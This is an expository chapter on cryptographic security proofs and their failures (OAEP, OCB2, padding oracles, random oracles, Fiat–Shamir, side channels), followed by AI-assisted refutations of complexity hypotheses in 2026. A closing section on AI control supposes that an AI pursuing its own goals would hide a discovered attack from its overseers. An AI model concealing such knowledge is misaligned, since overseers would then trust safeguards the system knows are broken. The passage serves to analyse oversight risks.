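The shared-key scheme from the previous section has a related weakness. Its ciphertext contains F_k(r) ⊕ m, so flipping a bit of that value flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker who knows where the amount is in an encrypted payment order can change it without being able to read it. Cryptographers call such schemes *malleable*.

In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack PKCS #1 v1.5, the format web browsers then used to encrypt session keys with RSA. Some servers revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format. An attacker could decrypt a recorded ciphertext by sending such a server roughly a million altered ciphertexts and collecting its yes-or-no answers. *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* classes this as a weak oracle, since it reveals only whether a ciphertext is valid. The format had no security proof, but a proof in the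 chosen-plaintext game wouldn't have ruled out this attack, because nobody in that game responds to the adversary's ciphertexts.

In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon proposed the definition that covers such attacks, called security against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack*. As Shoup describes it in *OAEP Reconsidered*, the adversary can submit any ciphertexts to a decryption oracle before it chooses its two messages, and any except the challenge itself after it receives the challenge. In a weaker version, the "lunchtime attack", the decryptions stop when the challenge arrives, as if the adversary could use the receiver's machine only while its owner was at lunch. That version would not cover the attack on 24. Shoup considers the adaptive version the right one for a general-purpose cryptosystem, partly because designers can then usually prove the security of larger systems that use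 the cryptosystem as a component.

### Mistakes in the proof

The industry standard's replacement for the old RSA format was RSA-OAEP. Bellare and Rogaway had published the general method, OAEP, in 1994. It works with any *trapdoor permutation* f, meaning a function like RSA that only the holder of a secret key can reverse. OAEP also uses two *hash functions*, G and H, which are fixed public functions whose outputs look random. To encrypt a message x, the sender appends a block of zeros, picks a random r, and computes

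s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by the zeros),
t = H(s) ⊕ r.

The ciphertext is f applied to s and t together. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

Someone who makes up a ciphertext without using the hash functions will almost certainly fail the zero check. So anyone who submits a valid ciphertext should already know the message inside it, and decryptions should be no use to them. The reduction relies on this idea, because it has to answer the adversary's decryption requests without the secret key. It keeps a list of the hash values the adversary asks for, and tries every pair of G and H queries until one reproduces the ciphertext. (It can see those queries because the proof treats G and H as oracles, an idealisation with problems of its own.)

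The list of the adversary's queries to G doesn't include r*, the value at which whoever encrypted the challenge evaluated G. The adversary never saw r*, but if it could turn the challenge into a different valid ciphertext with the same r*, it wouldn't need to query G there. The reduction would then reject a ciphertext that the real receiver would decrypt. Shoup pointed this out in 2000. The 1994 argument covered only lunchtime attacks, but for six years people had believed that OAEP was provably secure against adaptive attacks.

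Shoup also showed that no standard proof could fill the gap. A proof that treats the adversary and the permutation as black boxes *relativizes*, meaning that it still works if everyone gains access to an extra oracle, whatever it computes. Shoup constructed an oracle that makes OAEP insecure with a particular one-way permutation, so no relativizing proof can show that OAEP is secure with every one-way permutation.

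RSA-OAEP itself is safe, but "essentially by accident, rather than by design", as Shoup put it. He proved this for RSA with exponent 3, using algebraic properties of RSA, and Fujisaki and colleagues extended it to every exponent. Their proof makes a stronger assumption about f, that an attacker can't recover even the s part of its input. For RSA, recovering s is as hard as recovering the whole input, so this assumption follows from the usual one that RSA is hard to invert.

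OCB2 uses a block cipher to encrypt and authenticate a message at the same time, so that the receiver can detect forgeries. It appeared in 2004 with a security proof and entered an ISO standard in 2009. In autumn 2018, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge messages after obtaining the encryption of a single, almost entirely known message. They had been re-reading the proofs for educational purposes, and at first they tried to fix what looked like a small flaw, because they believed the design was sound. Within three weeks, other cryptographers had extended the attack to recover whole messages.

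The joint paper *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traces the flaw to a component called XEX*, which is secure only when used under certain restrictions that OCB2 doesn't always follow. The attacks require no weakness in the underlying block cipher, and they don't work against OCB1 or OCB3. The paper also gives provably secure repairs for OCB2. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", although he noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years.

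### Secure parts in an insecure combination

OCB2 used a secure component incorrectly, but a system can also be insecure when its designer meets every component's conditions. Suppose we encrypt a message to keep it secret and, to prevent forgery, attach a tag that only someone with a shared secret key can compute. The security definition for tags requires only that nobody can forge one, so a tag can meet it even if it contains a complete copy of the message. If we send such a tag with the ciphertext, anyone who sees the tag can read the message, even though the encryption is secure and the tag is unforgeable.

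Real designers don't put messages in their tags, but a subtler version of the problem affected TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Older versions computed a tag on the message, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted everything. The receiver decrypted, checked the padding, and then the tag. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker who can tell a padding error from a tag error can gradually decrypt a message. The next year, he and colleagues used differences in a server's response time to recover an email password. The encryption mode and the tags each had a security proof, but neither proof covered what the receiver revealed by checking the padding before the tag. Encrypting first and then tagging the ciphertext is safer, because the receiver can reject altered ciphertexts without decrypting them.

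There are too many combinations to write a new game for each one. *Simulation-based* definitions instead specify what the system should achieve by describing an imaginary trusted party that does it. For secure messaging, the trusted party takes a message from the sender, hands it to the receiver, and tells the attacker only the message's length. A real protocol is secure if attackers can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't also achieve against the trusted party. To prove this, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, an efficient algorithm that interacts only with the trusted party but produces everything the attacker would have seen in the real protocol. Semantic security makes the same kind of comparison.

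In 2001, Ran Canetti strengthened this approach so that it would survive combination, and called the result *universal composability*. His definition adds an *environment*, Z, which represents everything else happening on the network. Z chooses the honest parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and talks to the attacker throughout. At the end it guesses whether it has been watching the real protocol or the trusted party. The protocol is secure if, for every PPT attacker A, there is a PPT simulator S such that for every PPT environment Z,

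|Pr[Z outputs 1 with the protocol and A] − Pr[Z outputs 1 with the trusted party and S]| is negligible.

The order matters here too. The simulator can depend on the attacker but has to work in every environment.

Suppose an online auction is secure when its bidders communicate through the trusted party, and we replace the trusted party with a real protocol that meets Canetti's definition. If this made the auction insecure, the auction and its attacker together would form an environment that can tell the protocol from the trusted party, which the definition rules out. If the auction uses the protocol many times, we use a hybrid argument, replacing one copy at a time. We can therefore analyse the messaging protocol once and use it in systems that nobody has designed yet.

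Some useful protocols can't meet such a demanding definition without help. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that commitment, in which one party fixes a value that it can reveal later but not change, is one of them. The environment interacts with the protocol as it runs, so the simulator can't save the environment's state and restart it, as the reduction did with the impostor in Schnorr's protocol. Commitment becomes possible if everyone shares a trusted random string. The basic composition theorem also assumes that the protocols keep their keys and other secrets separate, and reusing one key in two protocols can still break both.

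### Hash functions are not random

The proofs for OAEP use the *random oracle model*, which treats a hash function as a truly random function that everyone, including the adversary, can query. When engineers build the system, they replace the random function with an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. They can't use a pseudorandom function instead, because it looks random only to people who don't have its key, and everyone has the code of a hash function.

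A security proof in the random oracle model does not guarantee that the real system is secure, as Bellare and Rogaway warned when they set out the method. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) constructs signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. These schemes refuted the belief, held by many cryptographers, that such a proof rules out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

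Canetti and colleagues' argument uses the fact that a real hash function has a description, s, which is itself a possible input. A signature scheme can behave normally but reveal its secret key when it receives an input x that describes a function whose output on x matches the hash function's. Finding such an x is practically impossible with a random oracle, because the oracle's answer is unrelated to whatever function x describes, but it is trivial with a real hash function, because s describes the hash function itself. Making this work for every possible hash function takes more machinery, since the signer has to check the input within a fixed amount of time. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any scheme in use had the same problem.

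For the next 27 years, all the examples were contrived in this way. Several involved the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, which turns a conversation between a prover and a verifier into a proof that anyone can check later. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 that the prover compute the verifier's random challenges itself, by hashing what it has already sent. In Schnorr's protocol, it would hash g^a to get c. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover has no more control over the challenge than it would with a live verifier, except that it can make repeated attempts.

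Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, which lets a verifier check a long computation without redoing it. Blockchains use related systems to check work done by outside computers. The challenges that a proof must pass come from a hash function, which the program being checked can also compute. Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that works out the challenges its own proof will face and arranges its internal values to pass them. The verifier then accepts a false statement about the program's output, whichever hash function the system uses.

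They also showed how to hide this trick. For any program and any output, they can write a second program that computes the same function but lets a prover "prove" the chosen output. Checking what a program computes is not enough, because security depends on how the program is written.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that the work began when the Ethereum Foundation asked Ron Rothblum to review a planned bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir. Rothblum was startled that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about the earlier counterexamples. The company Polyhedra, which sold a version of the proof system, quickly patched it. Eylon Yogev and Gal Arnon proposed another defence a month later. Both fixes require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program can't contain the hash function's code. That limit may be too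 strict for some applications, and Rothblum noted that a different attack might get around it.

Experts disagree about how dangerous this attack is. Justin Thaler is more worried in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier doubts that the result will lead to practical attacks and calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived". Yogev thinks a thief could easily use it to steal money. Canetti also considers it serious, because programmers often rewrite code for different operating systems and a malicious change could go unnoticed. The danger seems to depend a lot on who supplies the program, because an attacker who can't influence its code can't use this attack.

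### Leaks that the model leaves out

An oracle in a security game reveals only its answers. A program on a real computer also takes longer over some answers than others, uses electricity and shares memory with other programs, all of which can leak information. Cryptographers call these leaks *side channels*.

RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power. A simple program goes through the secret exponent bit by bit, squaring at every step and doing an extra multiplication when the bit is 1, so its running time depends on the key. Paul Kocher described timing attacks on RSA and other systems in 1996. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted RSA keys over a local network from servers running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Their attack didn't contradict any security proof for RSA encryption, because the adversary in those proofs can't measure how long decryption takes.

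One remedy is to include the leaks in the model. Barthe describes a popular policy called *constant-time*, under which the adversary sees the condition at every branch in a program and the address of every memory access. In some versions, the adversary also sees the size of the numbers in operations whose duration varies. A program satisfies the policy if none of this depends on secrets. Researchers have built and formally verified tools that enforce the policy on assembly code. Checking assembly code is safer than checking source code because compilers sometimes fail to preserve security properties.

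The new model still omits some side channels. In 2022, researchers used an attack called Hertzbleed to recover keys from constant-time code. Modern processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data being processed. The running time therefore depended on the data too, even though the program's branches and memory accesses revealed nothing.

### Proofs that lose too much

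Even if a proof is correct and the product matches it, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The reduction for the pseudorandom-function scheme turned an attacker into a distinguisher that took about as long and was nearly as successful. Other reductions produce algorithms that are much slower or much less successful than the attacker.

Suppose a reduction turns any attacker into a solver for a hard problem, but the solver needs 2^40 times as much work as the attacker. If solving the problem takes 2^128 steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88, or 88-bit security. The machine imagined earlier, which would need about 10^13 years to try 2^128 keys, could try 2^88 in ten years.

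Losses like this are easy to incur. The hybrid argument for a list of ℓ ciphertexts loses a factor of about ℓ, which is 2^40 for a service that encrypts a trillion messages. *Concrete security* tracks these factors, which the usual definition ignores because they are polynomial. To restore a 128-bit guarantee after a loss of 2^40, the designer would need a problem with 168-bit hardness. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the best general attacks take a number of steps close to the square root of the group's size, so this means using 336-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones, which makes the system slower.

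A reduction may be loose because the proof is clumsy or because the scheme really is weaker than the problem it is based on, so looseness alone doesn't show that an attack exists. Suppose 2^40 people each have their own 128-bit key and the attacker needs to break only one of them. A random guess matches somebody's key with probability about 2^−88, so the 40 bits can be a real loss of security.

RSA-OAEP's repaired proof is also loose. Its reduction tries all pairs of the attacker's G and H queries. Because the hash functions are public, an attacker could plausibly compute each one 2^60 times, and the reduction would then evaluate RSA up to 2^120 times. Its guaranteed chance of success also falls by a factor of 2^60. Factoring a 1024-bit RSA key directly takes only about 2^80 steps by the usual estimate, so such a slow reduction gives no security guarantee for keys of that size. Shoup criticized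 his own general reduction for OAEP+, a modified version of OAEP, for the same reason, and noted that the reduction of Fujisaki and colleagues was even less efficient.

An extreme example concerns the Diffie–Hellman protocol, which lets two people agree on a secret over a public line. One sends g^a, the other sends g^b, and both can then compute g^(ab). An eavesdropper who can solve the *discrete logarithm problem*, finding a from g^a, can compute the secret too. For decades nobody could prove the converse in general, that anyone who can compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b can also find a from g^a. *A Little Advice Suffices* (Zhou, 2026) proves it for every group whose size is a prime p, if the solver receives a short string of advice that depends only on p. For a 256-bit p, the advice is less than a kilobyte.

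The reduction follows an idea that Bert den Boer and Ueli Maurer developed around 1990. The solver can add hidden exponents by multiplying g^a by g^b, which gives g^(a+b), and can multiply them by using the Diffie–Hellman attacker to get g^(ab). It uses this arithmetic to place a, shifted by a known random amount, on a second curve described in the advice. The size of that curve's associated group has only small prime factors, so the solver can split the search for a into many small searches and recover a from the results.

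Maurer could not prove that a suitable curve always exists. He needed short intervals to contain enough whole numbers with only small prime factors. Zhou uses a more complicated type of curve, which allows longer intervals, and fills the gap with a theorem OpenAI published in September 2026 about the Riemann zeta function. Zhou developed the proof in dialogue with two of Anthropic's Claude models, then checked each step.

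"Small" prime factors can still be huge. The reduction's running time grows as the 103rd power of the length of p in bits. For a 256-bit p, that is about 2^824 steps even ignoring the constant factor, while known methods find the discrete logarithm directly in about 2^128 steps. Zhou therefore says that the result has no implications for concrete security at real key sizes. Alexander May and Carl Richard Theodor Schneider had already given concrete reductions for some standardised curves in 2023.

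### Is "proof" the right word?

Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Igor Shparlinski had called a fast reduction of this kind a "holy grail" in 2011. Koblitz and Menezes, the best-known critics of security proofs, argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography and produced misleading papers. They objected to loose reductions presented as guarantees, to heavy reliance on idealised models, and to the word "proof", which suggests more certainty than a conditional result can provide.

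Hugo Krawczyk published the HMQV protocol in 2005, presenting it as a provably secure improvement on an older protocol. He argued that the proof made it safe to skip a check on incoming public keys. Menezes found an error in the proof and described attacks that the check would have prevented. The proof had made the design less safe, because Krawczyk relied on it when he removed the check.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), accusing Koblitz and Menezes of basic philosophical mistakes and of misunderstanding 25 years of theoretical research. Goldreich had himself criticized some security proofs in the 1998 paper he co-wrote against random oracles, but he still thought cryptography needed rigorous analysis. In 2007, Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory, arguing that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstood what security results meant in practice. He asked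 both groups to think more carefully about this.

The OCB2 episode supports both critics and defenders of security proofs. The error in its proof went unnoticed for 14 years, and the standards body accepted the scheme during that time. But Inoue and Minematsu found the weakness by checking the proof, where they could see exactly which conditions XEX* needed and where OCB2 broke them. They would have had no such conditions to check if the only evidence for OCB2 had been that it survived known attacks. The proof also made repair easier, because cryptographers could restore the missing condition and leave the rest of the design alone.

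If the proof is correct, reviewers don't have to imagine every strategy an attacker might use within the rules of the game. They can instead check whether the rules allow everything a real attacker can do, whether the software leaks anything extra, and whether the parameters are large enough. This is still a lot of work, and the failures above show how easily experts can get it wrong. But the list is finite, and reviewers can settle most of it by examining the system, though not the hardness assumption.

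## What happens if the problem assumed to be hard is not?

Reviewers can check a proof, a program or a key length, but they can't check that nobody will ever find a fast way to factor large numbers. If somebody does, reductions to factoring will still be correct but will no longer protect anyone. So cryptographers' reasons for believing that a problem is hard matter a lot. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems appear to have overturned several such beliefs that computer scientists had held for decades.

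### Why anyone believes a problem is hard

People believe the problem is hard mostly because many others have tried and failed to solve it. In 1991, RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers for anyone to factor. In 2020, after nearly three decades of better algorithms and faster computers, researchers factored an 829-bit number from the list, using about 2,700 years of processor time. RSA keys in use are normally at least 2048 bits long.

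Links between problems make this evidence stronger, because a failed attempt to solve one problem is also evidence that others are hard. They can also show that hard cases are common. Suppose a program finds x from g^x for only 1% of inputs, and it fails on the input we want to solve, y = g^x. We multiply y by g^r for a random r and run the program on the result, which is a random element of the group. After about a hundred tries with different values of r, we can expect one correct answer, x + r, from which we subtract r to get x. So within one group, discrete logarithms can't be hard for only a few inputs.

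In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor added the requirement that somebody should be able to refute the assumption in public. The assumption that factoring is hard easily meets this requirement. A challenger publishes the product of two random primes, and anyone with a fast factoring algorithm can reply with the factors, which are quick to check. Cryptographers call an assumption *falsifiable* if they can write it as a game in which an efficient challenger can tell whether the adversary has won.

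Some assumptions don't have this form. One is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, that anyone who is given g and g^s and produces a pair C and C^s must know the number c for which C = g^c. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some program produces such pairs and that no efficient procedure can extract c from the program, and there is no simple test for that. These assumptions are hard to avoid altogether. In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved that no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can establish the security of the very short proofs that many blockchains use, at least in their general form.

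### Five possible worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything then known about hard problems. He imagined a schoolteacher trying to embarrass the young Gauss by setting problems the boy couldn't solve.

| World | What the teacher can do | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | nothing, because P = NP or something close to it | only methods that need no hardness, such as the one-time pad |
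| Heuristica | hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss | the same |
| Pessiland | easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but without knowing the answers either | the same |
| Minicrypt | set hard problems and know the answers, because one-way functions exist | shared-key encryption and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | agree on a secret with the other pupils while Gauss listens | public-key encryption as well |

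Most cryptographers work as if we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out the other four worlds. Pessiland is the worst of them, because most problems are hard but the hardness can't be used to keep secrets. P ≠ NP holds in Heuristica and Pessiland too, so it isn't enough for cryptography.

### An hour on one processor core

People have broken candidates for Cryptomania before, without AI. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed *SIDH* in 2011 as a way for two people to agree on a secret. The method was meant to resist quantum computers. Each person takes a secret walk through an enormous network of elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Finding a path between two given curves, known as the isogeny problem, seems to be very hard.

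SIKE, an encryption scheme based on SIDH, reached the fourth round of the US standards agency's competition in early July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key from the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary processor core. SIKE's designers had intended that version to be about as hard to break as 128-bit AES.

Castryck and Decru's attack on SIDH did not solve the general isogeny problem. In SIDH, each person also has to publish where their walk sends certain points, so that the two walks lead to the same secret. The attack relied on those points, using a theorem that had been available since 1997. *The Supersingular Isogeny Problem in Time and Memory p^(1/3+o(1)), Unconditionally* (Delgado, 2026) gives an algorithm for the problem without the extra points, but it still takes roughly the cube root of p steps,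 where p is a prime hundreds of bits long. Nobody had a reduction showing that SIDH was as hard as the general problem, so years of failure to solve the general problem were little evidence that SIDH was secure.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

*3-SAT* asks whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, where each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off ...". Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and better algorithms have reduced this to about 1.31^n. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ above zero. If so, better algorithms would not be able to bring the base arbitrarily close to 1.

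On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant δ works. The algorithms also count the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

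*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. There are three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, we can't count solutions for each rule separately and multiply. Instead, we introduce a number T and replace switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. As T varies, the total follows the line 5 − 2T. If we know the line's height and slope at T = 1, we can calculate the 5 at T = 0 without counting the original puzzle's solutions directly. For large puzzles the line becomes a complicated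 curve, and most of the difficulty is in finding enough values of T where the puzzle splits with little computation. OpenAI proves its best bound by another method, which combines small tables along a network.

The improvement is tiny. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant hidden in the O were 3, a puzzle would need over 10^126 switches before OpenAI's general bound fell below 2^n. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, they also traced the actual constants through the proof. It guarantees a speed-up only for puzzles too large for anyone to write down, where the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

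According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI reported that its model found the proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review, but they have said that nobody should treat their participation as certification. At their request, OpenAI agreed to publish all its raw data.

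Lean's proof checker is a small program, and versions in several programming languages make an undetected bug unlikely, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists this as the first of four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any Lean proof. The question is serious for ETH because the statement has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as a step.

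Many researchers already treat ETH as false, including Brunner and colleagues. They show that much of the research built on it still holds under an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents, and they list fallbacks in case that hypothesis fails too. Hundreds of papers relied on ETH even though Williams had publicly doubted it for years. He told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that he felt vindicated.

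### More hypotheses, and elliptic curves

Other hypotheses were refuted within weeks of ETH. The 3SUM Hypothesis held that deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n^2 steps, and the APSP Hypothesis that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n^3. Fischer (2026) reports in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both. The paper also refutes a third hypothesis, about finding groups of items in which, for example, every three are compatible. Checking every group of four takes n^4 steps, and the new algorithm takes n^3.99999. Fischer calls the result "almost entirely due to AI" and says that it came out of a long chat with ChatGPT and that Claude then refined it.

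None of this directly threatens a cipher, since cryptographers already count an attack that takes n^4 steps as efficient. It does show, though, that proving certain methods fail rules out only those methods, much as a security proof rules out only the attackers its game allows. Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas had proved that a broad class of algebraic algorithms needs about n^4 steps for the four-item problem. Their theorem is correct, but it covers only algorithms that combine the inputs in one fixed order. Fischer's algorithm splits the calculation into many pieces and, for each piece, uses whichever of two orders takes fewer steps.

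Refuting one hardness assumption can also undermine other results that reductions connect to it. When the Hyperclique Hypothesis was refuted, an already published reduction showed that a hypothesis about evenly spaced numbers was false too, and Fischer lists dozens of other results that have lost their basis. Similarly, if somebody solved the problem underlying a set of cryptographic reductions, the security proofs that assume it is hard would lose their basis.

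The claim most directly relevant to cryptography concerns elliptic curves, which protect most web connections and cryptocurrencies. In ordinary finite fields, algorithms that exploit the structure of numbers find discrete logarithms much faster than general methods. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), nothing comparable was known for elliptic curves in general. On 7 October, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake warned that AI-discovered mathematics might break elliptic-curve signatures within months. In his post, reprinted in Exame's *Mover criptomoedas para 'carteira virgem' por causa da IA* (2026), he cited the fall of 3SUM and the curves' rich structure. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the assumptions had weakened, according to The Block's *Crypto industry split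 over Justin Drake's AI warning* (2026).

Some evidence came three weeks later, on 28 October, when Eike Kiltz and seven co-authors released a preprint with a subexponential algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the algorithm assumes the ETH results are correct, and they describe those results as still under review. If the ETH proofs hold, the algorithm is a serious theoretical advance, but its implications for today's keys will remain largely unknown until somebody works out the constants.

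### What this means for ciphers

Encryption does not rest on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), because ETH concerns the hardest 3-SAT instances of each size, whereas a cipher needs problems that are hard for nearly every random key. ETH could be true in Heuristica, where public-key encryption is impossible, and false in Cryptomania, where public-key encryption exists.

An algorithm for the hardest cases also works on the easier ones, so a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would break nearly everything. But the new algorithms are far too slow. We can turn the search for an AES-128 key into a 3-SAT puzzle, but this takes many thousands of switches, for the values inside the cipher as well as the 128 bits of the key. With 6,000 switches and a hidden constant of 1, the new bound is about 2^4,400 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result is not a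 security threat, but that later improvements might require stronger encryption. In a longer version of his answer in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, he added that they might also make data encrypted years ago readable.

A subexponential attack doesn't necessarily violate the definition of security, which only rules out polynomial-time attacks, but it does make users lengthen their keys. The best factoring algorithms have been subexponential for decades, so RSA needs keys of about 3072 bits for 128-bit security and about 15,360 bits for 256-bit security. Elliptic curves have needed only about 256 and 512 bits. If a practical subexponential attack on elliptic curves appeared, they would lose their main advantage, which is their short keys.

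We can't tell how much longer keys must be just from knowing that an attack is subexponential. Against a 256-bit curve, an attack taking 2^(√256) = 2^16 steps would run instantly on a phone. With a constant factor of 10 in the exponent, it would take 2^160 steps, more than the 2^128 of known attacks.

Longer keys also do not always restore security. In 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel broke a supposedly 128-bit-secure system that relied on discrete logarithms in a special type of finite field. Some cryptographers then proposed keeping the system but using numbers of about 16,000 bits. In 2019, the three researchers and two colleagues solved a 30,750-bit case of the problem, according to Global Security Mag's *Researchers hail the demise of an online security algorithm* (2019).

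The better remedy is usually to switch to a different hard problem. Large quantum computers would break both RSA and elliptic curves, so cryptographers were already moving to encryption based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Designers can also combine an old scheme with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If public-key encryption failed altogether, we would be in Minicrypt, where signatures based on hash functions would still work. Drake thinks hash functions are safer than curves because the people who design hash functions try to leave as little mathematical structure as possible. This is a plausible but unproven judgment about where people will find algorithms.

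### Algorithms that exist but nobody knows

A hardness assumption is a claim about every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has discovered. An algorithm that refutes the assumption therefore shows that it was always false. If the ETH proofs are right, ETH was already false in 1999. SIKE failed its security definition on the day its designers proposed it, and it stayed safe until 2022 because potential attackers didn't know how to break it.

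Phillip Rogaway examined an extreme case in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006). A hash function such as SHA-256 should be *collision-resistant*, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. But there are 2^257 inputs of 257 bits and only 2^256 outputs, so collisions must exist. A program that prints two colliding inputs therefore exists, and it runs in an instant. So the statement "no efficient algorithm outputs a collision" is literally false for SHA-256 and for every other fixed hash function that shortens its input. SHA-256 is useful because nobody knows how to write that program.

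A random key avoids this problem for encryption, because a program with one key written into it fails for nearly all others, but an ordinary hash function has no key. Rogaway's solution was for the reduction to give an explicit method for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision, so that anyone who knew how to break the protocol would also know how to find a collision. The theorem can then be stated without assuming that no collision-finding program exists.

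Keys don't completely remove the difficulty. In *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange pointed out that a program can contain a huge table of precomputed results. For a standard 256-bit elliptic curve, they described an algorithm that uses such a table to find any discrete logarithm in about 2^85 steps. Building the table would take about 2^170 steps, far more than the ordinary attack. The usual concrete definition of security counts only the finished program's steps, so by that definition the curve does not have 128-bit security, although nobody can exploit this. They concluded that the definitions were measuring the wrong thing.

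An algorithm is *non-uniform* if it may depend on extra information, called advice, for each input size, however hard that advice is to find. Zhou's reduction from discrete logarithms to Diffie–Hellman is non-uniform, and its advice just identifies one suitable curve. A solver without the advice can search for a curve, but Zhou proves only a subexponential running time for that version, instead of a polynomial one.

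### Does the attacker's intelligence matter?

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose putting a cryptographically protected rule checker between an AI system and the machinery it controls. They argue that cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level" if the assumptions are valid and the keys stay secret. From this they conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cipher only by trying every key. They calculate that for a 256-bit key this would take about 6 × 10^47 years, even if every person on Earth used a 128-core processor.

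The first claim is correct under its conditions, because if no efficient algorithm solves the problem, no AI system limited to efficient computation can, however clever it is. But the conclusion about trying every key doesn't follow. The arithmetic is right, but it also made the insecure substitution cipher look safe. Nobody attacks RSA by trying keys either, because factoring is vastly faster. Wang and colleagues cite factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves as examples of well-established assumptions, and all three have far more structure to exploit than a search through random keys.

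The security guarantee holds only if the assumptions are valid, and this is where an adversary's intelligence matters most. Whether a problem is hard doesn't depend on who is trying to solve it, but our evidence that it is hard depends on who has tried. Decades of failure by human mathematicians show that an algorithm is difficult for humans to find. They are much weaker evidence that it would be difficult for a system that finds mathematics humans have missed, and the events of 2026 suggest that such systems already exist. Under Rogaway's approach, a hash function is treated as safe because no human knows a collision, so the guarantee covers only attackers who don't know one either.

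The lack of a published attack is also weaker evidence that a problem is hard than it used to be. An AI system pursuing its own goals would have a reason to hide any attack it found, and its overseers would then be relying on an assumption that the system knew to be false.

Cryptography can still be useful against a capable AI. Finding a new algorithm may be hard even for a very intelligent system, and some problems may have no fast algorithm. But a designer who wants protection against an AI that is better than people at finding algorithms should prefer problems with little structure, use keys much longer than known attacks require, and, where possible, combine two assumptions so that the system stays secure if one of them fails.

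### Guarantees that need no assumption

Where the cost is bearable, designers can avoid hardness assumptions altogether. The one-time pad does this for secrecy, and a similar trick prevents forgery. The sender and receiver share two random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, where p is a large prime. To authenticate a message m, also a number in that range, the sender attaches the tag

t = am + b modulo p.

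A forger who has seen m and t wants a valid tag for a different message. For each possible tag on the new message, exactly one pair (a, b) gives both that tag and the tag t on m, so all p tags are equally likely. Any forgery therefore succeeds with probability 1/p, whatever algorithm or computing power the forger has. As with the pad, every message needs fresh key material, because tags on two different messages made with the same pair reveal a and b.

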